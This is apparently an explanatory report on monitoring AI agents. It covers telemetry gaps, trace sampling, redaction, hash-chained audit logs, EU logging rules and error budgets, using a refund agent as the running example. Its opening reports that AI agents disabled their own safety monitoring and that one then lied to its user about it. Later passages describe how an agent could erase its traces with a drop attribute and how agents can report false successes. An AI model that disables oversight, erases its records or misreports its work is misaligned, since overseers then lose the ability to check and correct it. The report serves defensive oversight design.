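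In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied this to its user. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, but one possibility it suggested was "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to complete its task.

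Asking an agent whether its monitoring still works is a poor check. It is better to keep the monitoring settings and the collector's credentials where the agent has no write access, and to send telemetry off the machine quickly so that a later change can't erase it.

Companies can't keep agents away from all monitoring code, though, because adding instrumentation is some of the most useful work a coding agent can do. A workable rule is that agents can propose changes to monitoring, but a person must approve them. Companies can then keep the detailed record from inside the program and check it against a gateway or kernel record that the agent can't edit.

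### When no telemetry arrives

If the dashboard shows no refunds between midnight and six, it may be that no customers complained, or that the agent issued 40 refunds and none of the spans arrived. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) points out that the two cases look the same on a dashboard, although only the second needs action. An alert on the failure rate won't catch the missing spans, because with no runs on record there are no failures to count.

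Telemetry can disappear without any agent interfering. According to setup instructions from SenseOn, a security company, Claude Code keeps working and gives no warning when it cannot reach a collector. If a company uses a script to supply its collector's login details and the script fails, the company receives no telemetry from that session until the script works again. The collector can also fail, and *OTel Collector metrics* (Praveen K B, 2026) describes one that passes its health check while its queue fills up and it begins to refuse data.

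A heartbeat is a signal that a system sends at regular intervals whether or not anything has happened, so a missing heartbeat is a sign that something is wrong. sysdesign-wiki, a reference site on system design, describes a common version in which engineers write an alert that fires all the time, send it to an outside service, and have that service page someone when the alert stops arriving. The outside service has to be independent of the monitoring system because the monitoring system can't report its own failure.

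A heartbeat tests only the path it travels. If it starts at the collector, it will keep arriving after someone has switched off telemetry in the agent's program. Claude Code emits a metric at the start of every session, which is useful for checking a new installation, but a missing metric may only mean that no sessions have started. A scheduled test run covers more of the path. The refund agent could process a dummy complaint every hour, and an alert could fire if the trace failed to arrive. This would still miss a single run that lost its telemetry while the others reported normally.

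Engineers find a loss like that by comparing counts from two points. Touffet and Olivier, in *How we measure data completeness at scale*, explain how the monitoring company Datadog does this for the data its customers send. Datadog divides its pipeline into segments and gives each item of data a unique identifier. It counts the items that enter and leave each segment, ignoring duplicates. If ten enter and nine leave, the segment is 90% complete. It multiplies the percentages for segments in sequence, so 98% followed by 96% gives about 94%.

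The counting system does not use Kafka, the queueing software that carries the data, and it kept running when a large Kafka cluster failed. To save money, it tracks only some items individually and adds the rest as weights.

But Datadog starts counting when data enters its own systems. If the refund agent's program never sends a span, the pipeline can be 100% complete and the refund will still be missing. The second count has to come from somewhere the agent's telemetry settings can't affect, and for refunds the obvious choice is the payment system's own records. With an hourly test run as the heartbeat, and leaving the test refunds out of both counts, an overseer could read the night's figures like this:

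| Test runs | Refunds in the agent's traces | Refunds in the payment records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 0 | 0 | Nothing happened |
| Arrive | 0 | 40 | Telemetry works in general, but the real runs are not reporting |
| Arrive | 37 | 40 | Three refunds went unreported |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | Telemetry or the agent has broken, but no money moved |
| Stop | 0 | 40 | Telemetry broke while the agent went on working |

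This works only if the payment system can tell the agent's refunds from those that staff issue, which is another reason to give each agent its own identity. Matching individual refunds is safer than comparing totals, because three missing spans and three duplicates would cancel out in a total. Matching shows only that the agent reported each refund, so the payment on order 1067 would pass this check.

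Coding agents have no payment records, but they leave other records that a company can count. It can compare the model calls in an agent's spans with the gateway's log or the provider's bill, or the commands in the spans with the kernel's record of programs started. Some mismatches will be harmless, since retries add extra calls and many systems send telemetry in batches that arrive minutes late, so the comparison should wait for late data. If the company stores only some of its traces, it has to count them all before it discards any, or every discarded run will look like a missing one.

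## Which traces should be kept, and what does sampling lose?

Large web services often store 1% or less of their traces. Some applications produce millions of traces an hour, and large clusters of machines produce more than 10 billion spans a day, according to Meyer and Cai's Datadog guide, *Control trace volume with OpenTelemetry tail-based sampling*. Most of these spans come from healthy requests that no engineer will look at, but they cost money to store and slow down searches.

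Sampling means keeping only some of the traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* explains that a small random share can accurately represent the rest, and that the busier the service, the smaller that share can be. This is enough for an engineer who wants to know how a service usually behaves, but an overseer may need to know what happened to one customer's refund, and the trace of that refund may not have been kept.

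### Deciding at the start of a run

In head sampling, software decides whether to keep a trace as the request begins. With a 1% rate, it works like this:

1. The first program to handle the request creates a trace ID, which is in effect a random number.
2. It compares the ID, or a number calculated from it, with a threshold that 1% of IDs fall below.
3. It puts the answer in the flag that `traceparent` carries to the next program.
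4. Each later program obeys the flag or repeats the calculation, which gives the same answer because the trace ID is the same.

The company therefore stores each trace whole or not at all, and no program has to hold spans in memory while it waits for a decision. But as Ertl (2021) points out in *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces*, the company may not know whether a trace will matter when it decides whether to keep it.

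OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that instrumentation should supply at the start of an agent span because they can be important for sampling decisions: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. None of them describes the agent's behaviour. In the run where the refund agent refunded order 1067 instead of order 1042, all five had the same values as they would have had in a correct run. The agent's name is not on the list, but it normally appears in the span's title, so an operator could at least keep more runs of the refund agent than of a sales agent.

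### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the refund agent handles 100,000 complaints a month, and 4% of its runs end in a technical error. A 1% sample contains about 1,000 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.8% to 5.2% for the error rate. A 10% sample narrows the interval to 3.6% to 4.4%.

Suppose the agent refunds the wrong order in five of those 100,000 runs. If the company keeps each run with probability *s*, it loses all *k* affected runs with probability (1 − *s*)^*k* and keeps at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

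| Sampling rate | Chance of keeping at least one of 5 affected runs | At least one of 20 | Affected runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 299 |
| 10% | 41.0% | 87.8% | 29 |
| 50% | 96.9% | Over 99.9% | 5 |

At a 1% sampling rate, the agent would have to refund the wrong order for 299 customers before the company had a 95% chance of storing at least one example. Someone would still have to notice the mistake in the stored trace.

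Sampling works for averages, which barely change when any one run is dropped, but it fails for rare, serious events. There may be only one run containing such an event, and a 1% sample will miss it 99% of the time.

### Deciding after the run

Tail sampling postpones the decision until the trace is complete, or should be. The work falls to the collector, the program that receives telemetry and forwards it to storage. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) documents the usual method:

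1. Every program sends all its spans to the collector, which groups them by trace ID. A company with several collectors has to route all the spans of one trace to the same collector.
2. The collector holds each group in memory, for 30 seconds by default.
3. It checks the group against the operator's rules, which can refer to errors, duration, the number of spans or the value of any attribute.
4. If a rule for keeping traces matches, it forwards the trace to storage. Otherwise, it deletes the trace. A rule for dropping traces overrides all the others.

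The collector holds up to 50,000 traces by default. When it is full, each new trace replaces the oldest one, even if the collector hasn't yet decided whether to keep that older trace.

*Observability*, a page from an online handbook on agents, recommends the common rule of keeping every error and 10–20% of successful requests. The rule works well for technical faults, but it can miss false successes, in which the agent says the task is done but the state of the system shows that it is not. The wrong refund was a false success. Every step returned a success code, so at a 10% sampling rate the company would have a 90% chance of deleting the trace.

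Suppose that of 1,000 runs, 50 end in errors, 30 are false successes and 920 are real successes. If the company stores every error and a tenth of the successes, it keeps 50 errors, about 3 false successes and about 92 real ones. The stored traces then contain about 17 errors for each false success, although the true ratio is less than two to one. If the collector records each trace's sampling rate, an analyst can correct the ratio by counting each stored success as ten. The other 27 false successes are still deleted, and a customer might ask about one of them.

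It is better to choose traces by what the agent did. OpenTelemetry's *Tail-Based Sampling with service.criticality* (2026) gives an example in which operators label each service by importance. The collector keeps all traces with errors, all traces from critical services such as payments, and half of those from the next level down. Under these rules, the company would have kept the trace of the wrong refund, provided the payment server's span had joined the agent's trace. An operator who records refund amounts can also keep the trace of every refund above a chosen sum.

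### Rates that adjust to traffic

Keeping a fixed percentage of traces wastes storage on common requests and loses unusual ones. Adaptive tail sampling sorts traces into classes and sets a sampling rate for each. Honeycomb's *Bringing the Most Advanced Sampling to the OpenTelemetry Collector* describes a version that the company is donating to OpenTelemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Adaptive Tail Sampling Processor* lists it as alpha, an early stage of development.

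The operator chooses which attributes make two traces alike, such as the services they passed through and their status codes. Honeycomb calls a trace's combination of values for these attributes its fingerprint. The software counts the traces with each fingerprint and uses the logarithms of those counts to divide the total number of traces it may keep among the fingerprints. By default, it recalculates the sampling rates every 15 seconds.

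For example, suppose the company wants to keep 10% of 11,100 runs, and the runs have three fingerprints with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 runs. The software divides the 1,110 places in proportion to the base-10 logarithms of those counts, which are 4, 3 and 2. The rarest class would get about 247 places but has only 100 runs, so the company can keep all 100 and split the spare places equally between the other two classes. It would then keep about 570 of the 10,000 runs and 440 of the 1,000.

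This could help with agents if the fingerprint includes the tools an agent used. Runs in which the refund agent skipped the policy would form a small class, and the company would keep most of them. But the refund of order 1067 used the same tools as a correct refund, so it would be in the largest class. The fingerprint also has to be fairly coarse, because if it includes the exact order of steps, an agent that varies them will produce a new class on almost every run, leaving no common class to sample less often.

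### Runs that outlast the wait

The refund run took 13.5 seconds, so a 30-second wait is long enough, but a coding agent might work for two hours. Software normally sends a span when its step ends, so the collector would decide whether to keep the trace after seeing only the first few steps. The `invoke_agent` span, which shows how long the run took and whether it ended in an error, would arrive nearly two hours after that decision.

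Suppose the coding agent causes a serious error after 40 minutes. If the collector still has its decision about the trace in memory, it applies that decision to the span that records the error, so it will probably delete the span. If newer traces have pushed the decision out of memory, the collector treats the span as a new trace, waits another 30 seconds and keeps it because of the error. An investigator then finds the error but no record of the 40 minutes that led to it. Operators can make the collector store its decisions for longer, but a late error still can't reverse an early decision to delete.

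The obvious remedy is to wait longer, but that takes more memory. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* estimates that a collector needs about 1 GB to hold 50,000 traces of 20 KB each. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts the record of a long agent task at more than 100,000 tokens, or about 400 KB at four bytes per token. Holding 50,000 traces of that size would take about 20 GB.

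Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, has added two ways to reduce the collector's memory use. The collector can check each span as it arrives and release the trace as soon as a rule determines whether to keep it, and it can hold waiting traces on disk. In a test with a five-minute wait, using both cut one measure of peak memory by 65% and another by 52%, but nearly doubled processor use. The test used a demonstration web shop whose stored traces averaged five spans, so the savings may differ for agents whose traces have hundreds.

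Operators can also set a maximum trace size, and the collector immediately deletes any trace that exceeds it to prevent overload. For agents, this limit would remove traces of the longest runs, in which the agent had the most opportunities to do harm.

*The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) proposes another approach, retroactive sampling. Each machine writes all its trace data to local memory and sends it to storage only after a program detects a symptom of trouble. Each request leaves a trail that shows which machines hold the rest of its trace. The method relies on symptoms appearing before newer data replaces the old. A slow response can be detected in time, but a customer who received the wrong refund may not complain for a week.

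### Harm spread over several runs

Some harm is visible only across several runs. Suppose a customer opens five conversations with the refund agent and gets a $40 refund in each for the same pair of headphones. Each refund looks reasonable on its own. If each run has an independent 10% chance of being kept, the chance that the company keeps all five is 1 in 100,000.

The company could instead sample by customer, keeping every run from 10% of them. The chance of storing all five of a customer's runs rises to 10%, but the chance of storing at least one falls from 41% to 10%. Sampling by run is better for finding an example of a common fault, while sampling by customer or conversation is better for following what one person and the agent did over time. A company can also use both schemes at once.

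OpenTelemetry's tail sampler groups spans only by trace ID, so the application has to choose which customers' traces to keep. It can calculate a number from each customer's ID, compare it with a threshold, and mark every span from the chosen customers with an attribute that makes the collector keep the trace. An example in OpenTelemetry's documentation uses `app.force_sample` for this. The example also includes `app.do_not_sample`, which makes the collector drop a trace regardless of the other rules. An agent that can edit its own instrumentation could use this second attribute to erase a run's trace, so operators should leave the drop rule out for agents.

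### The cost of keeping everything

MLflow argues that companies shouldn't sample agent traces the way they sample web requests. The same prompt rarely produces the same output twice, so a deleted trace may have been the only evidence of why an agent acted as it did. MLflow has a commercial interest in this advice because it makes software for tracing agents, but OpenTelemetry also advises against sampling when a service produces only tens of small traces a second. The refund agent, at 100,000 runs a month, is well below that rate, with one trace every 26 seconds.

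The refund run used 12,530 input tokens and 276 output tokens. If every model-call span includes its full input and output, the text takes up about 51 KB. A month of runs comes to about 5 GB. If basic cloud storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping that month of runs would cost about 10 cents a month.

Long runs take up far more space because the agent resends the conversation with every model call. Suppose a coding agent makes 50 calls while its conversation grows evenly to 100,000 tokens. It sends about 2.5 million input tokens. Storing each call's full input on its span takes about 10 MB per run, 25 times as much as storing the conversation once. A company with 100,000 such runs a month would add a terabyte each month, and each terabyte would cost about $20 a month to keep at the same assumed price. Searchable storage in a monitoring product can cost many times more.

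Even so, storing a trace costs far less than running the agent. If input tokens cost $1 per million, that coding run would cost $2.50 in input alone, while its 10 MB trace would cost $0.0002 per month in basic storage. For most agents, the contents of traces are a stronger reason to delete them than the cost of storage.

### Personal data and secrets in traces

Telemetry can contain secrets even when nobody records prompts. Kröhling (2026), in *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry® Pipelines, and How to Find It*, describes a bank whose monitoring vendor received one of its passwords. An engineer had started a Java program with the password in the command, and OpenTelemetry copied the whole command onto every span. Kröhling's company, OllyGarden, has also found login tokens in web addresses, customers' phone numbers in metrics and clinicians' street addresses in logs. OllyGarden sells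 a tool that looks for such leaks, and most of its examples came from test systems, so they don't show how common the problem is in live services.

A leak into telemetry matters because many more people can usually search a monitoring system than can log in to the machines it monitors. Recording an agent's messages, which OpenTelemetry does not do by default, adds whatever customers type and tools return to the telemetry.

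Redaction removes sensitive text before storage. The simplest method searches for patterns, such as the format of an email address, and replaces each match with a label. Kröhling warns that a single pattern or list of forbidden names catches only a fraction of the leaks, because a tax number, a login token and a street address look nothing alike.

Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the refund agent sends a receipt to the wrong customer, redaction may replace both email addresses with the same label, which hides the mistake from a reviewer. A company can instead replace each address with a code calculated from the address and a secret key. Each address gets its own code, which is the same every time, so a reviewer can tell whether two addresses match without reading either. The key has to stay secret because anyone who had it could calculate the codes for a list of known addresses and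 look for matches.

Another approach is to ask users for permission to collect their prompts. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that always collects metrics but collects traces with prompts only from users who have agreed. No answer is preselected, and if the software can't read a user's choice, it assumes a refusal. Every span carries the choice as an attribute, so the collector can remove the content if a program is still using an old setting. This respects users, but those who agree are not a random sample, and someone who intends to misuse an agent can refuse, which leaves the company to investigate using records that contain no conversation.

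### What an audit needs

An engineer fixing a fault needs a few good example traces and can usually delete them within weeks. An auditor who must confirm that the agent never refunded more than $500 without approval needs a record of every refund, kept for as long as anyone may ask about it, and a way to tell whether anyone has altered the records.

Engineers usually detect alterations with a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and any change to the data gives a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, gives each row of its log a number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. The row's own hash is calculated from its contents, its number and the previous hash. If someone changes a refund from $120 to $89, the row no longer matches its hash. If they replace that hash too, it no longer matches the copy in the next row.

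Someone with full control of the log could still recalculate every row. Regularly depositing the latest hash in a place they can't alter guards against this. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that others still have to trust a company that runs such a log entirely within its own systems.

A hash chain also can't reveal events that were never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The same paper proves that signatures and hashes on the records a company submits can't establish that an agent broke no rules, because the records would look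 the same if the company had left out a violation. Proving a violation is easier because it requires only one authentic record of the action and a complete list of the agent's permissions.

A chain built over a 10% sample would pass every check even though 90% of the runs were missing. Companies should build the chain before they sample, at a gateway or payment system that every refund must go through.

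Long retention conflicts with deleting personal data, and removing a row breaks the chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) suggests that companies either keep enough of the proofs to check the remaining records or accept a date before which nobody can check them. *aiAuthZ* takes the first option. After the retention period, it erases the encrypted contents of a row but keeps the row, its hash and the decision. The chain still works because the hash covers a short code for the contents instead of the contents. The remaining row may still count as personal data if it identifies a customer.

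### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. High-risk uses include hiring and credit assessment, so this requirement would normally cover an agent that assesses loan applications but not one that refunds headphones.

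The logging duty does not apply yet. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The EU postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the law, but there isn't yet one they can follow for logging.

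Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention sampling. Sampling the basic record is risky, because a lender that kept 1% of its agent's runs would struggle to trace a decision that an applicant challenged. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, wrongly presents those contents as a minimum for every high-risk system. The same notes cite Article 26(6) as requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months.

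*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for a decision, or from a reviewer who approved it without really checking. Logs for a loan agent, for example, would need to record what the reviewer saw and did as well as what the agent recommended.

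### Compliance evidence from telemetry

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform, built on OpenTelemetry, that produces compliance records directly from telemetry, and illustrates it with an agent that helps approve loans. Software in the agent's program records each step, blocks some unsafe requests and redacts personal data before the telemetry leaves the machine. Compliance staff then review selected traces and record their decisions. The platform combines policies, run histories, incidents and reviews in one file, links the evidence to articles of the AI Act, and adds a hash so readers can detect later changes.

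This would save a company a lot of work assembling documents. But most of the evidence starts inside the agent's program, and the hash can't show whether the program reported everything. By default, the software also limits nested spans to ten levels, which could cut off the deepest steps when agents call other agents. Traccia stores governance records separately from raw traces, and it deletes the raw traces on a schedule set by the customer's billing plan. An auditor could therefore see that someone approved a trace but be unable to open it. A company using such a system should keep raw traces at least as long as the records of their approval.

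*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) addresses an earlier problem: compliance staff often don't know which AI systems their company runs. The framework searches the telemetry in existing monitoring products for systems missing from the official register. It also checks security settings with temporary, read-only access, without collecting prompts or source code.

This protects privacy, but checking the settings shows only that someone has turned redaction on, and Kröhling's examples show how much redaction can miss. The search also can't find an agent that sends no telemetry, and sampling makes agents that run rarely harder to find. If an unregistered agent runs 20 times a month and the company keeps 1% of traces, the agent has about an 18% chance of appearing in the traces kept that month.

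### A tiered scheme

Companies can avoid choosing between a complete record and a private one by separating what the agent did from what people said to it. They can keep a brief record of every action for a long time and the full content of selected runs for less. Because many complaints arrive late, it also helps to hold all conversations for a short period before deleting those that nobody has selected. For the refund agent, the scheme might look like this:

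| Record | Which runs | Contents | Retention | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action record | All | Agent and version, customer, order named in the complaint, order refunded, amount, approvals, final status | A year, or longer if the law requires it | Engineers and auditors |
| Held conversation | All, with consent where the law requires it | Messages and tool results, encrypted, with credentials removed | 60 days | Nobody, unless a reviewer gives a reason |
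| Selected conversation | Errors, refunds above $100, complaints, the first runs of a new version, and all runs of a random 5% of customers | The same | Until the review ends | Named reviewers |

Many of the fields in the action record follow the *Observability* handbook, which recommends recording the user, the tool calls, the permission decisions and the final status of every run. At about 1 KB per run, 100,000 runs a month would take up about 100 MB. The gateway or payment system should record each refund, because the agent can't edit records there, and should add the record to a hash chain before any sampling.

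A program could compare the two order numbers in every action record and find the refund of order 1067 without anyone reading the conversation. The random 5% is for problems nobody has thought to write a rule for. It would contain few examples of a rare failure, but the company could use it to estimate how often more common failures occur.

The stored conversations matter most when the agent fails to act. If it promises a refund but never calls the payment system, the action record contains no refund to check, and only the conversation shows the promise. The 60-day retention period should therefore be longer than customers usually take to notice that their money hasn't arrived.

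## Can an agent's behaviour be held to a service level objective?

A company that records its refund agent's actions in every run can count how often the agent refunds the wrong order. A service level objective (SLO) would set a limit on that count. Whether this works for an agent depends on what the company counts as a bad run and whether bad runs all do about the same amount of harm.

### The arithmetic of an error budget

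To the SLI and the error budget, engineers add a third measure, the burn rate:

- SLI = good events ÷ valid events
- Error budget = 1 − SLO
- Burn rate = observed share of bad events ÷ error budget

Suppose a retailer's refund agent handles 1,000,000 runs in a month and has an SLO of 99.9%. Its error budget is 0.1%, or 1,000 bad runs. If 400 of the first 500,000 runs go wrong, the SLI is 99.92% and the agent can have 600 more bad runs that month.

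The burn rate is how fast the agent is using up its budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly until the end of the period. The agent handles about 1,389 runs an hour, so if 20 fail in one hour, 1.44% of runs have failed and the burn rate is 14.4. Those 20 failures use 2% of the month's budget. The next table applies burn rates from Google's *Alerting on SLOs* to this agent.

| Burn rate | Share of runs that are bad | Bad runs per day | Time until the budget runs out |
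|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 33 | 30 days |
| 2 | 0.2% | 67 | 15 days |
| 10 | 1% | 333 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 100% | 33,333 | 43 minutes |

The company also has to decide which events are valid. It would leave out its own test refunds, and it might want to leave out conversations that customers abandon. But customers may abandon a conversation because the agent has misunderstood them, and excluding those conversations would raise the SLI by hiding failures.

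### Indicators that carry over

Availability, latency and cost mean much the same for an agent as for any other service. *Dashboards & Dragons* (Griffith and Furino, 2025) presented sample objectives for the platform that gives Bloomberg's developers access to language models. One requires the first token of a reply to arrive within 500 milliseconds for 99.9% of requests over a rolling day. Another requires 99.9% of requests to return something other than a server error (a 5XX code). Software can check both without evaluating the reply's content.

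An operator can apply these objectives unchanged to an agent's model calls but needs separate ones for a whole run. In the 13.5-second refund run, the last model call started after about 10.7 seconds. Even if every call had produced its first token within 500 milliseconds, the customer would have waited about 11 seconds for the first word of the final reply.

Speed tests can mislead for a similar reason. Griffith and Furino give typical ratios of input to output for such tests, from about 3:1 for a single chat exchange to 30:1 for long summaries. The refund run's ratio was about 45:1, so a test designed for chat would be a poor guide to its speed.

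For cost, the share of runs under a limit is a better measure than the average. If 999 runs cost $0.35 each and one runaway run costs $150, the average is still just under $0.50.

Griffith and Furino name the correctness of a model's output as a key issue but set no objective for it.

### What counts as a good run

Task success needs a new definition, but it is easy to keep the old one by accident. A sample program in Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for the company's open-source reliability software, records a run as good whenever the agent's code finishes without an error. It would count the refund on order 1067 as good, and also any run in which the agent promised a refund but never issued it.

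For the refund agent, a good run could be one that passes three checks:

1. The agent refunded the order named in the complaint.
2. The refund was no larger than the price.
3. If the reply promised a refund, the payment records contain one.

A program can do the first two from the action record. The third requires something that can read the reply, such as an LLM judge, and the company then has to correct the success rate for the judge's mistakes. The company learns of some failures only when a customer complains a week later, so the success rate for recent days is provisional.

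A policy compliance objective has to specify whether failed attempts count. If the agent tries to refund $600 without approval and the payment system refuses, no money moves, but the agent has still ignored a rule. A company should count attempts and completed violations separately, because attempts are better evidence about the agent and completed violations about the controls around it.

Human takeover is harder to score because it can be either a failure or the right decision. If the agent hands over an ambiguous complaint, it has probably done well. A target of "fewer than 5% of runs handed to staff" would count that handover against the agent and give it a better score for guessing. For a fairer indicator, staff would need to review a sample of runs, including some that the agent did not hand over, and mark whether a person should have taken over.

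These definitions also matter when one company buys an agent from another. A service level agreement is a contract in which a provider promises to meet certain objectives. *AgentSLA* (2025) points out that AI agents have no agreed quality model on which to base such contracts. It proposes both a quality model, which extends the international software quality standard ISO/IEC 25010, and a formal language for writing the agreements. Until the industry adopts something similar, the buyer of a refund agent has to define a correct refund in the contract.

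### Microsoft's specification

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced open-source tools for governing agents, including a package called Agent SRE. Its draft specification, *Agent SRE Governance* (Microsoft, 2025), requires eight indicators, including hallucination rate and calibration gap. The hallucination rate measures how often the agent makes things up, as judged by an LLM. The calibration gap is the difference between the agent's average predicted confidence and its actual success rate.

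| Indicator | Default target | Period | What the target leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 99.5% | 30 days | What counts as success |
| Correct choice of tool | 99.9% | 7 days | Whether the tool received the right order number |
| Response time | 5 seconds at the 95th percentile | 1 hour | Whether this covers one step or a whole run |
| Cost per task | $0.50 on average | 24 hours | Whether a few runs cost far more |
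| Policy compliance | 100% | 24 hours | Harm that no written rule covers |
| Length of delegation chain | At most 3 | 24 hours | What each agent in the chain did |
| Hallucination rate | At most 5% | 24 hours | How often the judge is wrong |
| Calibration gap | At most 0.05 | 30 days | Whether the agent is most confident when it is wrong |

These defaults don't fit together well. If a task takes six tool calls and one wrong choice spoils it, an agent that chooses correctly 99.9% of the time will complete only 99.4% of tasks, which misses the task success target. At a million runs a month, the hallucination target allows 50,000 runs with made-up statements, while the task success target allows 5,000 failures.

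The specification turns a target into a 30-day error budget. A burn rate of 2 triggers a warning, and a burn rate of 10 triggers a critical alert. When the budget runs out, the software only sends an alert by default, but it can also block new deployments, slow the agent down or cut it off. The specification also ranks incidents from P1 to P4. A missed objective is P2, which alerts the team. Any policy violation is P1, which pages someone immediately and isolates the agent.

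The severity ranking is sensible, but the budget arithmetic is wrong. In one worked example, 5 of 100 events fail against a budget of 0.5%. The usual formula gives a burn rate of 5% ÷ 0.5%, or 10. The specification first divides the budget by the number of seconds in 30 days, so it gets a burn rate of about 25.9 million. With that formula, an agent with fewer than about 52 million events a day would set off the critical alert at its first failure.

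In another example, the specification adds 1.0 to the consumed budget for each bad event and compares the total with 0.005. One failure therefore exhausts the budget, no matter how many runs succeed. The total doesn't fall when old failures leave the 30-day period, so the budget stays exhausted. By default, the software keeps only the latest 100,000 events, which cover three days for the million-run agent.

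The tutorial's sample output contradicts the specification by showing a budget of 0.005 as not exhausted after five bad events. Anyone adopting the package should first run it on a known mix of good and bad runs and check the results by hand. They should also expect to translate its telemetry, since it uses names such as `agent.tool.name` where OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.tool.name`.

### A late answer and a deleted database

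An error budget counts every bad event equally. *The CASE Framework* proposes a single budget for an agent's decisions, equal to (1 − SLO) × the number of decisions. Policy breaches, invented actions and cost overruns count against it, as do ordinary failures. The agent gets less autonomy as the budget runs out.

Suppose the million-run agent has a budget of 1,000 bad events and deletes a customer database. The deletion uses 0.1% of the budget, the same as one reply that cost too much. If little else went wrong that month, the agent would still qualify for more autonomy. In another month, 1,000 slightly expensive replies would exhaust the budget and the agent would lose its autonomy, although nobody had been harmed. The budget doesn't account for severity, but *The CASE Framework* also requires human approval for high-consequence actions.

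A budget can also hide harm to a small group. If 5,000 of the million runs involve customers who write in a language the agent handles badly, the agent could fail in 15% of those runs and use only 750 of the 1,000 bad runs the budget allows.

One argument for counting small failures is that they warn of large ones. Herbert Heinrich, an American safety researcher, made a similar argument about factory accidents in the 1930s. Surfing Complexity's *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (2021) disputes it for software, arguing that large incidents cost organisations much more than small ones and that error budgets don't help to reduce the risk of large ones. This seems right for agents when small and large failures have different causes. For example, an agent can delete a database only if someone has given it permission to, and counting late replies caused by a slow model won't reveal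 that permission.

Treynor Sloss, who created SRE, has come to a similar view. In *Tenets of SRE* (2017), he called 100% the wrong reliability target for almost everything. But in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that Google's products now have losses that must never occur, or "error budgets of zero". They say error budgets worked well for web services that stored little data, but privacy breaches and data loss must be prevented entirely.

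A Google program reduced the computing quota of services that seemed not to need it. In 2021, it received wrong figures for a critical service and scheduled a cut far below what the service was using. The program waited several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone. The cut then caused a major outage. An error budget would have shown no problem during those weeks, because nothing had failed yet.

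Google now looks for such situations in advance with a method called STPA. Engineers take each action a system can perform and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities, which for the refund agent might be:

- It doesn't issue a refund it has promised.
- It refunds the wrong order.
- It issues the refund before checking the policy.
- It stops partway through a refund that needs several payments.

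Engineers then work out what could lead to each one and add controls. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that engineers found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems, with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis. Unlike an error budget, this method doesn't need failures to learn from, but it depends on the engineers' ability to imagine what could go wrong.

### Separate limits and outright prohibitions

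The alternative to one budget is a separate limit for each level of severity, with no allowance at all for the worst events. For the million-run refund agent, the limits might be:

| Event | Monthly limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reply takes more than 30 seconds | 10,000 | Engineers work on speed before new features |
| Customer has to ask twice for a refund they are owed | 1,000 | The company stops releasing new versions |
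| Agent refunds the wrong order | 20 | Staff approve every refund until engineers find the cause |
| Agent refunds more than $500 without approval | None | The payment system refuses, and staff investigate any refund that gets through |
| Agent sends one customer's data to another | None | The company stops the agent and investigates |

If speed and refunds have separate error budgets, fast replies cannot make up for wrong refunds. A company could instead keep one budget and give each event a weight, such as 1 for a slow reply and 50 for a wrong refund. That works when all the harm is financial, but for other harms someone would have to decide how many slow replies are as bad as one leaked address.

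Microsoft's material contains both approaches. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a Microsoft blog post, mosiddi (2026) explains that the toolkit restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy, and calls this "the same error-budget model" that SRE teams use. Under this rule, if the million-run agent makes three tool calls per run, it could violate policy 30,000 times a month without losing any capabilities. A sample policy in the same post requires two approvals before an agent can delete anything, however well it has behaved.

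A prohibition works best when the tool enforces it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require that no tool used by Google's agents be able to take down production on its own, whoever calls it. The error budget is still one of several inputs they use to assess an action's risk, along with the time of day and any incidents in progress.

Defenders of error budgets reply that every system fails sometimes, and that it is more honest to say how often. Google's *Embracing Risk* adds that extreme reliability is expensive and slows new features, and that users rarely notice the extra reliability because their phone or network fails more often than the service does. This last reason doesn't apply to severe harm, since customers will notice a leaked address even if their phone or network is unreliable.

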